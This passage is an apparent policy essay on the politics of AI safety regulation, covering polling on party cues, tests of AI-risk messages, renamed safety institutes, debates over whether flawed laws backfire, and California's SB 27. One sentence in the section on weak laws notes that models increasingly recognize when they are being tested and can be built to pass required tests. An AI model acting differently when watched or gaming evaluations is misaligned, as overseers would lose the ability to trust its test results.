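A December 2025 poll by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, gives a rough idea of how a party label might affect opinion on AI. The pollsters first described a bill to stop states from regulating AI, which 57% of Democrats opposed and 30% supported. They later told Democrats that the proposal came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, and asked what Democratic leaders should do. This time, 70% wanted the leaders to oppose it and 15% wanted them to support it. Because the same people answered two different questions,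 the increase in opposition does not isolate Trump's effect.

Most cue experiments measure opinions within minutes of people seeing the cue. Tappin and Hewitt (2023), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, asked Americans about five policies again after three days and found that about half of the effect remained. If so, a shift of 11 points would shrink to between five and six. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the rest also fades. In real politics, leaders also repeat their cues and opponents respond to them.

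Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that party cues had less influence on people who received information about the policy. Encouraging people to think harder was not enough to reduce that influence. A campaign for an AI bill therefore has a reason to explain what the bill requires before a party leader comments on it.

### Which warnings about AI move people

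*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, came last.

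This method ranks messages against each other without a control group, so it doesn't show whether any of them persuades people or changes their behaviour. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom connected the worry with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Some of the researchers also work for organizations that run campaigns. For a policy designer, the most useful result may be that the three messages about children scored about equally well. A theme that works in several wordings is more likely to survive paraphrase by journalists and politicians. By contrast, one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the overall score of the mental health theme.

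Across three experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. People were already more concerned about the present harms, which fits the ranking that Trippenbach and colleagues found.

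Social Change Lab measured willingness to act in a March 2026 randomized trial that presented different AI harms to 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the trial to argue that campaigners should not open with extinction.

Telling people that powerful AI will arrive soon seems to have little effect. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made them slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The experiment did not measure support for safety rules for developers, which might depend more on the date.

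Opponents of regulation often warn that it would let China take the lead. When the polling firm Change Research made voters choose in an April 2026 survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but that more of them wanted it than opposed it. A forced choice is a tougher test than asking whether people like safety, but the survey described the risk in one sentence, while opponents in a real campaign would spend months describing it.

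Campaigns can also combine several themes. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious tested messages on AI risk in focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face breach, and ending with future catastrophes. The firm reports that this order worked with all four groups. Focus groups can show how people react to particular words, but they are too small to show how many voters would react the same way.

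The effects of a message can last for weeks. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment on hog farming in which people who saw a news story favouring regulation were 24 percentage points more supportive than people who saw one opposing it. The gap was 25 points three weeks later. In another experiment, an argument about the economic benefits of letting Bulgaria and Romania join the EU raised support by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was still 0.81 points two weeks later. AI is in the news far more than hog farming, so competing stories might weaken the effect of a single message faster.

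### Broad support and few votes

Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 60% of Americans want more regulation of AI, with support in both parties, but few named AI as a top issue. 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know, so either party could still become the one people trust more on AI.

AI is also less partisan than other issues, though party loyalty still matters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he has. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats said yes, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. This may be partly because people know little about AI. Boffa, Levi and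 colleagues (2026) used an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to study why AI had not strongly divided voters. They found limited knowledge, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action.

Party differences over AI may be growing. An Axios and Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans' views had improved and Democrats' had become much worse. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. With Trump in office, a Democrat can want strict rules but distrust the officials who would apply them. Trust could reverse under a Democratic president, so a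 law that relies on public trust in the agency enforcing it may lose one party's support whenever the other wins an election.

A legislator can lose votes by backing a popular rule. Suppose 60% of voters support a safety rule and 30% oppose it, but only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 5% of the opponents. A legislator who backs the rule gains 0.6% of the electorate and loses 1.5%. With twice as many supporters as opponents, the legislator avoids a net loss only if supporters are at least half as likely as opponents to change their vote over the rule. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic because people give AI low priority. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that the public considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

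Demand Progress asked voters how they would react if their member of Congress supported blocking state AI laws. Nearly half said they would be less likely to vote for that member, and 30% said more likely. These answers probably exaggerate the effect on votes, because the question focuses people on one issue. On election day they also consider prices, immigration and their own party.

Voter surveys are even weaker evidence about legislators, who also have to consider donors, party leaders and companies in their districts. Politicians' own opinions also differ by party. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of regulating how AI is used. Voters can also approve of "stricter rules" without having a view on the questions that divide legislators, such as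 whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The Senate sided with public opinion when it voted against the moratorium on state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

### From "safety" to "security"

Changes in official language show how politicians judge their audience, although they are weaker evidence than experiments because much else changed at the same time. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By February 2025, when the series reached Paris, it was called the "AI Action Summit", and US Vice President JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." G7 leaders made a similar shift, according to Lawfare, from a 2023 code of conduct that dealt mostly with reducing risk to 2024 documents that gave more attention to benefits.

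When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also narrowed the institute's job. The institute kept the work closest to catastrophic risk, testing models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the government said the institute would not work on bias or free speech.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission changed from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Earlier that year, its parent agency had told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from a list of the skills it expected of them. CAISI still kept enough expertise to test Anthropic's safeguards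 during the June 2026 dispute. The new name may have helped it survive under an administration hostile to the word "safety", but it did not give CAISI control over its own work, since officials later told it to pause its public reports.

### Leicht's case against reframing

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, argued in early 2025 that AI safety had a partisan reputation that new wording could not remove. In 2023, advocates could be the first to explain AI to politicians, and could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about controlling big technology companies. Two years later, politicians thought they understood AI, and an aide could quickly find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht predicts that legislators will notice when familiar advocates return with familiar proposals under the name "AI security".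 He writes that winning support from both parties requires giving up some of the old proposals.

Leicht saw three possible sources of political power and thought AI safety lacked them all. The public approved of it but did not base their votes on it. Democrats had not made it a priority, though Republicans associated it with them. And its proposals required too much money and political capital to pass through "Secret Congress", a nickname for bipartisan lawmaking that is possible because few people are watching. He also warned advocates against easy victories in state legislatures, since opponents could blame the whole movement for any badly written law.

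Later events support parts of this argument. A Republican administration began reviewing frontier models in 2026, but only after Anthropic's Mythos had demonstrated a danger to computer networks, and through a process the president called voluntary. That danger and a narrower demand led to reviews that a new label probably could not have produced. Republican Jay Obernolte's sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act also shows that the partisan reputation was less permanent than it looked in 2025. Leicht's advice about the states has held up less well. SB 53 became the model for New York, Illinois and two federal proposals, although state AI laws also provoked the lawsuits and preemption campaign he might have expected.

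Leicht had earlier suggested building expert institutions before seeking binding rules. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) praised the AI safety institutes for gaining expertise while largely avoiding party conflict. Six months later, the American institute had a new name and mission. Its staff could still do useful work, so the investment was not wasted. But an institution that depends on an executive branch can become partisan even if it makes no controversial decisions.

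### Preparing for a policy window

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests three things advocates can do in such periods. They can make better arguments for safety. They can also propose measures that serve other goals, provided they are honest about it, such as AI-assisted vaccine development, government monitoring of AI capabilities, and planning for cyberattacks on essential services. A government that cares mainly about growth or national security might want all of these anyway. Advocates can also write detailed plans for rules that have no chance of passing yet, so that the plans are ready if an accident or a startling new AI capability makes governments more receptive.

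The last idea resembles the political scientist John Kingdon's theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three streams that develop largely separately: problems that get officials' attention, proposals that specialists have been working on, and political conditions such as elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a problem or a political change lets someone join all three. It may close within months because attention moves on or officials feel they have already done something. Specialists who start drafting after it opens may be too late.

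The summer of 2026 looked like such a window. The Hugging Face breach supplied the problem, and politics became more favourable after the Democrats won the midterms in November. Some proposals already existed, such as the broader definition of an incident in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which California's legislators could return to. But a theory of windows is easier to apply in hindsight. If nothing passes during a period, there may have been no window, or advocates may have missed one.

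Leicht adds a reason for patience. Rules against future dangers impose costs now and bring benefits later, so advocates seeking early support describe frightening scenarios, and their qualifications tend to get lost in short meetings and news reports. If the danger is slow to arrive, politicians may dismiss the next warning. He acknowledges that waiting makes less sense if the first serious accident could be catastrophic. The advance drafting that Whittlestone recommends avoids much of this conflict, since a finished plan can be kept until it is needed and no one has to predict when that will be.

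### Simple messages and simple laws

A message has to be simple to spread, and a legislature in a hurry may write an equally simple law. A campaign about mass deaths, for example, can produce a law that covers nothing less severe. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident depends mostly on serious harm, and California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell outside it. Lobbying and late amendments also shaped that definition, so the campaign's message does not fully explain it.

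More popular messages have the same problem. Worry about children can lead to limits on companion chatbots, and worry about jobs can lead to retraining grants, neither of which addresses a model able to design a weapon. The security message has already led to a narrow result, the cyber-only benchmark in Executive Order 14409. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that mobilizing people around everyday harms will also create demand for measures against larger risks, but they did not examine this in their message test. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi show that fear of catastrophe leaves concern about everyday harms intact, but they don't show whether concern about everyday harms makes people care about catastrophe.

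A campaign can reduce this danger by making the duty its message. "Companies must tell the state when their AI breaks into someone else's computers" is short, and a legislator who remembered only that sentence could still write roughly the right law. An opponent could call the duty unnecessary but would have trouble describing it as an ideology. A slogan such as "make AI safe" lets whoever drafts the bill decide what it requires. Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination was broad enough that the Justice Department could attack it as "woke".

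Barber and Pope cite research showing that party cues lose influence when members of the same party disagree in public. A bill with Republican and Democratic sponsors is therefore harder for one leader to turn into a marker of party identity, especially if the sponsors speak up before the leader does. But a president can still pressure sponsors from his own party to withdraw.

Menon and Zhang found that predicting nearer dates barely changed people's opinions. Opponents can also quote a missed prediction for years. It is therefore safer to build a campaign on an incident that has already happened, although this can mislead people too. Those who know AI risk only through the Hugging Face breach may conclude that better network security would solve the problem, so the campaign also has to explain why the next incident could look different.

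## Whether a badly implemented safety law is worse than none

Legislators who hurry to respond to an incident will probably get some details of the law wrong. Supporters usually say that a flawed law is better than nothing. Some people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously disagree, because they think a flawed law could make one more likely. No data can settle this yet, because the first frontier-safety laws are less than two years old and the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. Both sides therefore rely on arguments and forecasts.

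A law's burdens can outweigh its benefits even if it slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The pessimists claim that a law would do more than waste resources, so they have to show how it would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Five ways a law could backfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, posted online in 2023, is a set of short stories about an imaginary federal AI safety agency. Some deliberately contradict each other. It predicts only that more than one of the patterns they describe would appear if heavy regulation passed, so the stories are less relevant to light requirements such as publishing a safety framework.

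In one story, a safety researcher named Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the official tests miss. The agency is delaying the model because it has become slightly worse at recognizing people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, and Alice's manager tells her to work only on that problem or be fired. Legislators wrote the rules before the newest hazard existed, the agency hasn't updated them, and the company treats passing the tests as the safety team's job. So the people who might have found the danger spend their time on compliance.

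This story assumes that without the law, Alice could have kept looking, which is doubtful. She had already spent two months on the problem without finding anything, and her manager's boss was losing patience. A company eager to launch might have reassigned her even without the law, or might have responded to the law by hiring other people to handle compliance. A law that prescribes detailed tests is more likely to divert people like Alice than SB 53, which lets large developers write their own frameworks.

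*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) gives an example of how politicians can reinterpret a warning about one harm as a warning about another. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's statement that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

Large companies would start to capture the agency through its permit process. In another of the 2023 stories, the agency repeatedly refuses a small team computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, while approving huge training runs by leading AI developers and defence contractors. The forms suit the big companies, which also know the officials. In a further story, a licensing law wipes out useful open models, and everyone then has to buy from a few developers, whose profits double. Tabarrok cites the National Environmental Policy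 Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, as a precedent. He says the law has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so a law that was a victory for environmentalists now slows the move away from fossil fuels.

Capture of this sort is common enough to be believable, but it is less clear that having fewer developers would make a catastrophe more likely. Companies with fewer competitors might feel less pressure to rush, and officials would have fewer companies to watch. Someone who mainly fears a small group gaining too much power would still consider having fewer developers a disaster. The effect also depends on whom the law covers. Mowshowitz points out that California's AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only frontier developers, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

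*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another online post from 2023, predicts that developers will pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid recertification. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing presented as an update of an older aircraft. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The prediction is plausible for any law that treats a "new" model differently from an updated one. But a developer that evades the rules behaves roughly as it would have without them. The law would do harm only if the label made customers or officials less careful, or if the developer built a worse product to keep the old label.

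A harsh law could push development abroad. A 2023 post describes a scenario in which a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into closing its AI companies and banning links between more than a handful of advanced chips. Researchers move to India and Australia, China carries on, and within one to four years the same dangerous systems exist in countries that care less about safety. Safety research done in the meantime on weak systems turns out to be useless. The post does not rate this exact sequence as very likely. It requires a near-total ban, an exodus of researchers, rapid catching up abroad and less careful foreign developers. If each of those four steps had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 13% chance. A duty to report incidents gives a company little reason to move, especially if it applies to anyone who sells in the country.

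Tabarrok's broadest objection is that governments would misuse control over AI. Politicians have little incentive to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of its victims would live in other countries and it might come after the next election. They have strong incentives to build better weapons and protect organized groups. He argues that governments raced each other to build nuclear weapons while regulating civilian nuclear power until the industry stagnated. With AI, they would likewise restrict private developers and train larger models for their armed forces, and they might be worse than the companies at making those models safe.

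But a government doesn't need a safety law to do any of this. Tabarrok mentions that the American military already has AI contracts with Palantir and Anduril. In June 2026, federal officials took control of access to Anthropic's newest models through export controls, though Congress had passed no frontier-safety law. A safety law could make such control easier if it creates a licensing agency, or harder if it limits emergency orders.

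### The comparison with no law

In a comment under Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that regulation often goes wrong but argued that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Another commenter asked why anyone who thinks governments are short-sighted would trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that the price of an asset reflects its future, so a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price. But the farmer owns the soil and so bears the loss, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on strangers, and a company can't lose more than it owns.

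Without a safety law, safety depends largely on voluntary promises. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was worried enough to call for slower progress but not to delay the company's stock-market listing. Amodei had compared METR's outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties.

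The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered Kokotajlo by warning against desperate measures. He argued that if people who expect doom are right, they will probably fail whatever they do. Their actions matter most if they are wrong, and in that case a drastic intervention could ruin a situation that would have turned out well. Ngo also thought there was a significant chance that the rules the most worried people consider sufficient would lead to totalitarianism, or would put governments in charge of a technical problem that companies would handle better.

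Much of this disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is without the law. Suppose a law is equally likely to work or to backfire. If it works, it removes a fifth of the existing risk, and if it backfires, it adds three percentage points. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80% expects the law to lower it by 6.5 points, while someone who puts it at 10% expects the law to raise it by half a point. The break-even point is an existing risk of 15%, so two people on either side of it will disagree about the law even if they agree about how well it will be run.

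Delay also means more deaths if AI would save lives. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, used the world's annual death rate of about 0.7% to estimate the deaths from pausing AI for a year. On that figure, a pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. His estimate is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that AI would otherwise prevent every death as soon as it arrived. Kokotajlo thought a one-year pause at the right moment would improve the odds by ten percentage points or more. Barnett doubted that any policy could do that, because he put the total risk at not much above 10%.

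Kokotajlo does not favour regulation in general. He worried so much about regulatory capture that he questioned his own work, and he feared above all a "selective pause" that exempted the biggest companies. At a minimum, he wanted developers to publish what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. He thought some detailed schemes would be better than a pause, but also easier to corrupt. That risk of corruption is an argument for simple rules, even when a complicated rule would work better if implemented honestly.

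### Aviation as a precedent

In reply to the 737 MAX comparison, people pointed out that air travel is extremely safe even though the industry has captured some of its regulation. Aircraft makers also spend effort on paperwork, and large companies have an advantage in certification. So a regulatory system can have these faults and still save many lives overall.

The aviation record shows that captured regulation is not always worse than none, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, where a failure might allow no second attempt. Everyone agrees on what a plane crash is, investigators can usually find its cause, and the industry can learn from one crash before the next. AI regulators may not have these advantages. AI experts disagree about whether current methods will level off harmlessly or lead to human extinction, so a law could lock in the views of whichever side happened to win a political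 fight.

### What a weak law can lead to

A law that only requires tests, reports and whistleblower protection has little direct effect on the worst risks. A required test might occasionally catch a serious problem, but a company can design its model to pass, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The larger benefits would come later, when a government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run could use the reports to learn who was able to carry one out. Published test results and protected employees could also expose a frightening failure early enough for legislators to respond.

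A weak law might also make a stronger one easier to pass. Psychologists call a similar effect in individuals the foot-in-the-door effect, where people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. But a 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence for it, with some results showing the opposite. The experiments also tested individuals rather than legislatures.

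The opposite worry is that a weak law makes legislators less willing to pass a stronger one, because they can say they have already dealt with AI. Campaigners may also spend time on it that they could have spent on something stronger, although they give up little by publicly supporting a bill that has no stronger rival. Requiring a company to follow its published framework may even lead it to promise less than it would have voluntarily.

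California's experience is some evidence against the fear that passing a weak law exhausts the political will for a stronger one, but it is only one case. AB 1 would amend SB 53, so the weak law gave legislators definitions and a reporting system to build on. Mowshowitz says AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". However, the Hugging Face breach happened between the two bills and might have led to a strong proposal even if SB 53 had never passed.

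Rejecting a flawed bill today could also lead to a cruder law passed in an emergency. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to slow AI development soon, either because they hear that it is speeding up or because incidents continue. If nobody has prepared a workable method, he thinks they may shut down a company or two, or ban new models. If he is right, a moderate law that slowed progress could protect the industry from a much harsher one.

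### A good state bill or a possible federal law

Much of the opposition to state safety bills came from people who accepted the danger but wanted Congress to act. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, argued that the federal government should regulate AI models. They worried that one state's attitude to risk might not represent the country's. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, made a similar case against New York's bill. His objections included vague terms, too few qualified auditors, an attorney general with too few resources, and penalties that were too small for large companies and too large for small ones.

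In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), Salib replied that nearly any law has these faults. He is sceptical of AI regulation in general and considers the average AI bill horrible, so he expected whatever Congress eventually passed to be worse than RAISE, which covered only the largest developers and let them choose their own precautions. He argued that one state law could not create a patchwork and that other states might copy it. If they passed conflicting laws instead, Congress could still preempt them later.

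Suppose, to illustrate Salib's comparison, that a state law is worth 10 units and a federal law that replaced it would be worth 30. If Congress has a 20% chance of passing the federal law even with the state law in place, supporting the state law has an expected value of 14 units (20% of 30 plus 80% of 10). Blocking the state law is better only if it raises the chance of a federal law above 47%. Opponents of state bills would therefore need to show both that a federal law would be better and that a state law makes Congress much less likely to pass one.

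Salib was right that states would copy each other, although New York moved towards California's text rather than the reverse. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the two laws as overwhelmingly similar. But the bill he defended, the RAISE Act, lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases and most of its penalties when it was amended. He was also right that Congress would not act soon. LawAI judged before the 2026 midterms that negotiations over preemption would most likely produce nothing, and Congress had still passed no frontier-safety law by early December.

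His expectation that a federal bill would be worse has proved only partly right. In *Congress Should Do Something*, another commentary from the institute, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but considered it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws. Preemption is a stronger reason to call a law worse than none than a prediction about what future officials will do, because anyone can read in the text which protections the law would remove. Drafters can also fix the problem by narrowing a clause.

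Some supporters of federal regulation want it to set only a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to go further and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. If a federal agency neglected its duties, state officials and injured people could still act. But companies would face more than one set of rules, which Ball and Rozenshtein wanted to avoid.

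### Why Mowshowitz accepted the risk

On 8 December 2026, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, endorsed SB 27, California's bill to limit the pace of AI development. He wrote that he would not have endorsed it a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He still sees that danger, but wrote, "I no longer think we can afford to not take that risk."

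His opinion of the officials who would run the law did not have to change, because shorter timelines make waiting riskier. Suppose a law passed now has a 50% chance of working, while a more careful one would take two years and have a 90% chance. If there is a 10% chance that the danger arrives within those two years, waiting gives an 81% chance of having a working law in time. If that chance is 60%, waiting gives only 36%, so the rough law is better. The two options are equally good when the chance of the danger arriving within two years is about 44%. This calculation leaves out the harm a failed law might do.

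The argument depends on the danger being close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, could be less than a year away. Mowshowitz relies on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

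That "if" matters, and outsiders can't check some of the evidence because the public report omits it. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. An AI system might speed up many research tasks and still be unable to choose a good research question.

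Mowshowitz also has to assume that rapid self-improvement would probably go very badly, that SB 27 would slow it, and that no better law will arrive in time. Leicht considers limits on computing for research fairly easy to game, so the bill's effect is uncertain even if the danger is real. The law could also come too late if self-improvement is less than a year away. White reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and an ordinary California bill signed that year would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house passed it as an urgent measure. The case for SB 27 is therefore strongest if the danger is near but somewhat further off than Mowshowitz fears.

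### Resilience as an alternative

Governments can also prepare society to withstand harm from AI, whoever builds it. Kapoor and colleagues call this resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience on the grounds that restricting access to dangerous models depends on a single chokepoint, and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions all at once.

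Kapoor and Narayanan would rather pay people to report software flaws, use AI to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that already find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Governments left these tools freely available, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down major websites.

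Much of this work needs less precision than a rule for developers. A hospital that repairs its software is safer whether the attacker uses a model trained with 10^24 operations, one trained with 10^27, or no AI at all. If forecasts of AI danger prove wrong, the repair still helps stop ordinary criminals. Partial success is useful too, since one hospital's repairs don't depend on another's.

DNA screening leaves less room for error. If 19 of 20 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the twentieth, so the rule must cover nearly every supplier. Officials must also decide which sequences to flag, and a poor list would miss dangerous orders or delay harmless research.

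Resilience is also harder for governments because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government is not known for doing this well. Presidents find it easier to restrict a few AI companies, which they can do alone. A legislature could also cut a hospital security budget with much less publicity than repealing an AI law would attract.

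Better-defended hospitals also can't do much about an AI system that improves faster than people can respond. Kapoor and colleagues expect human institutions to limit how quickly AI changes society, which would give defenders time to adapt. Mowshowitz expects that time to run out. Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right, a short delay before a model's release can help defenders, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could be useful for this reason. The few months gained would help most if hospitals and software companies had the money and staff to use them.
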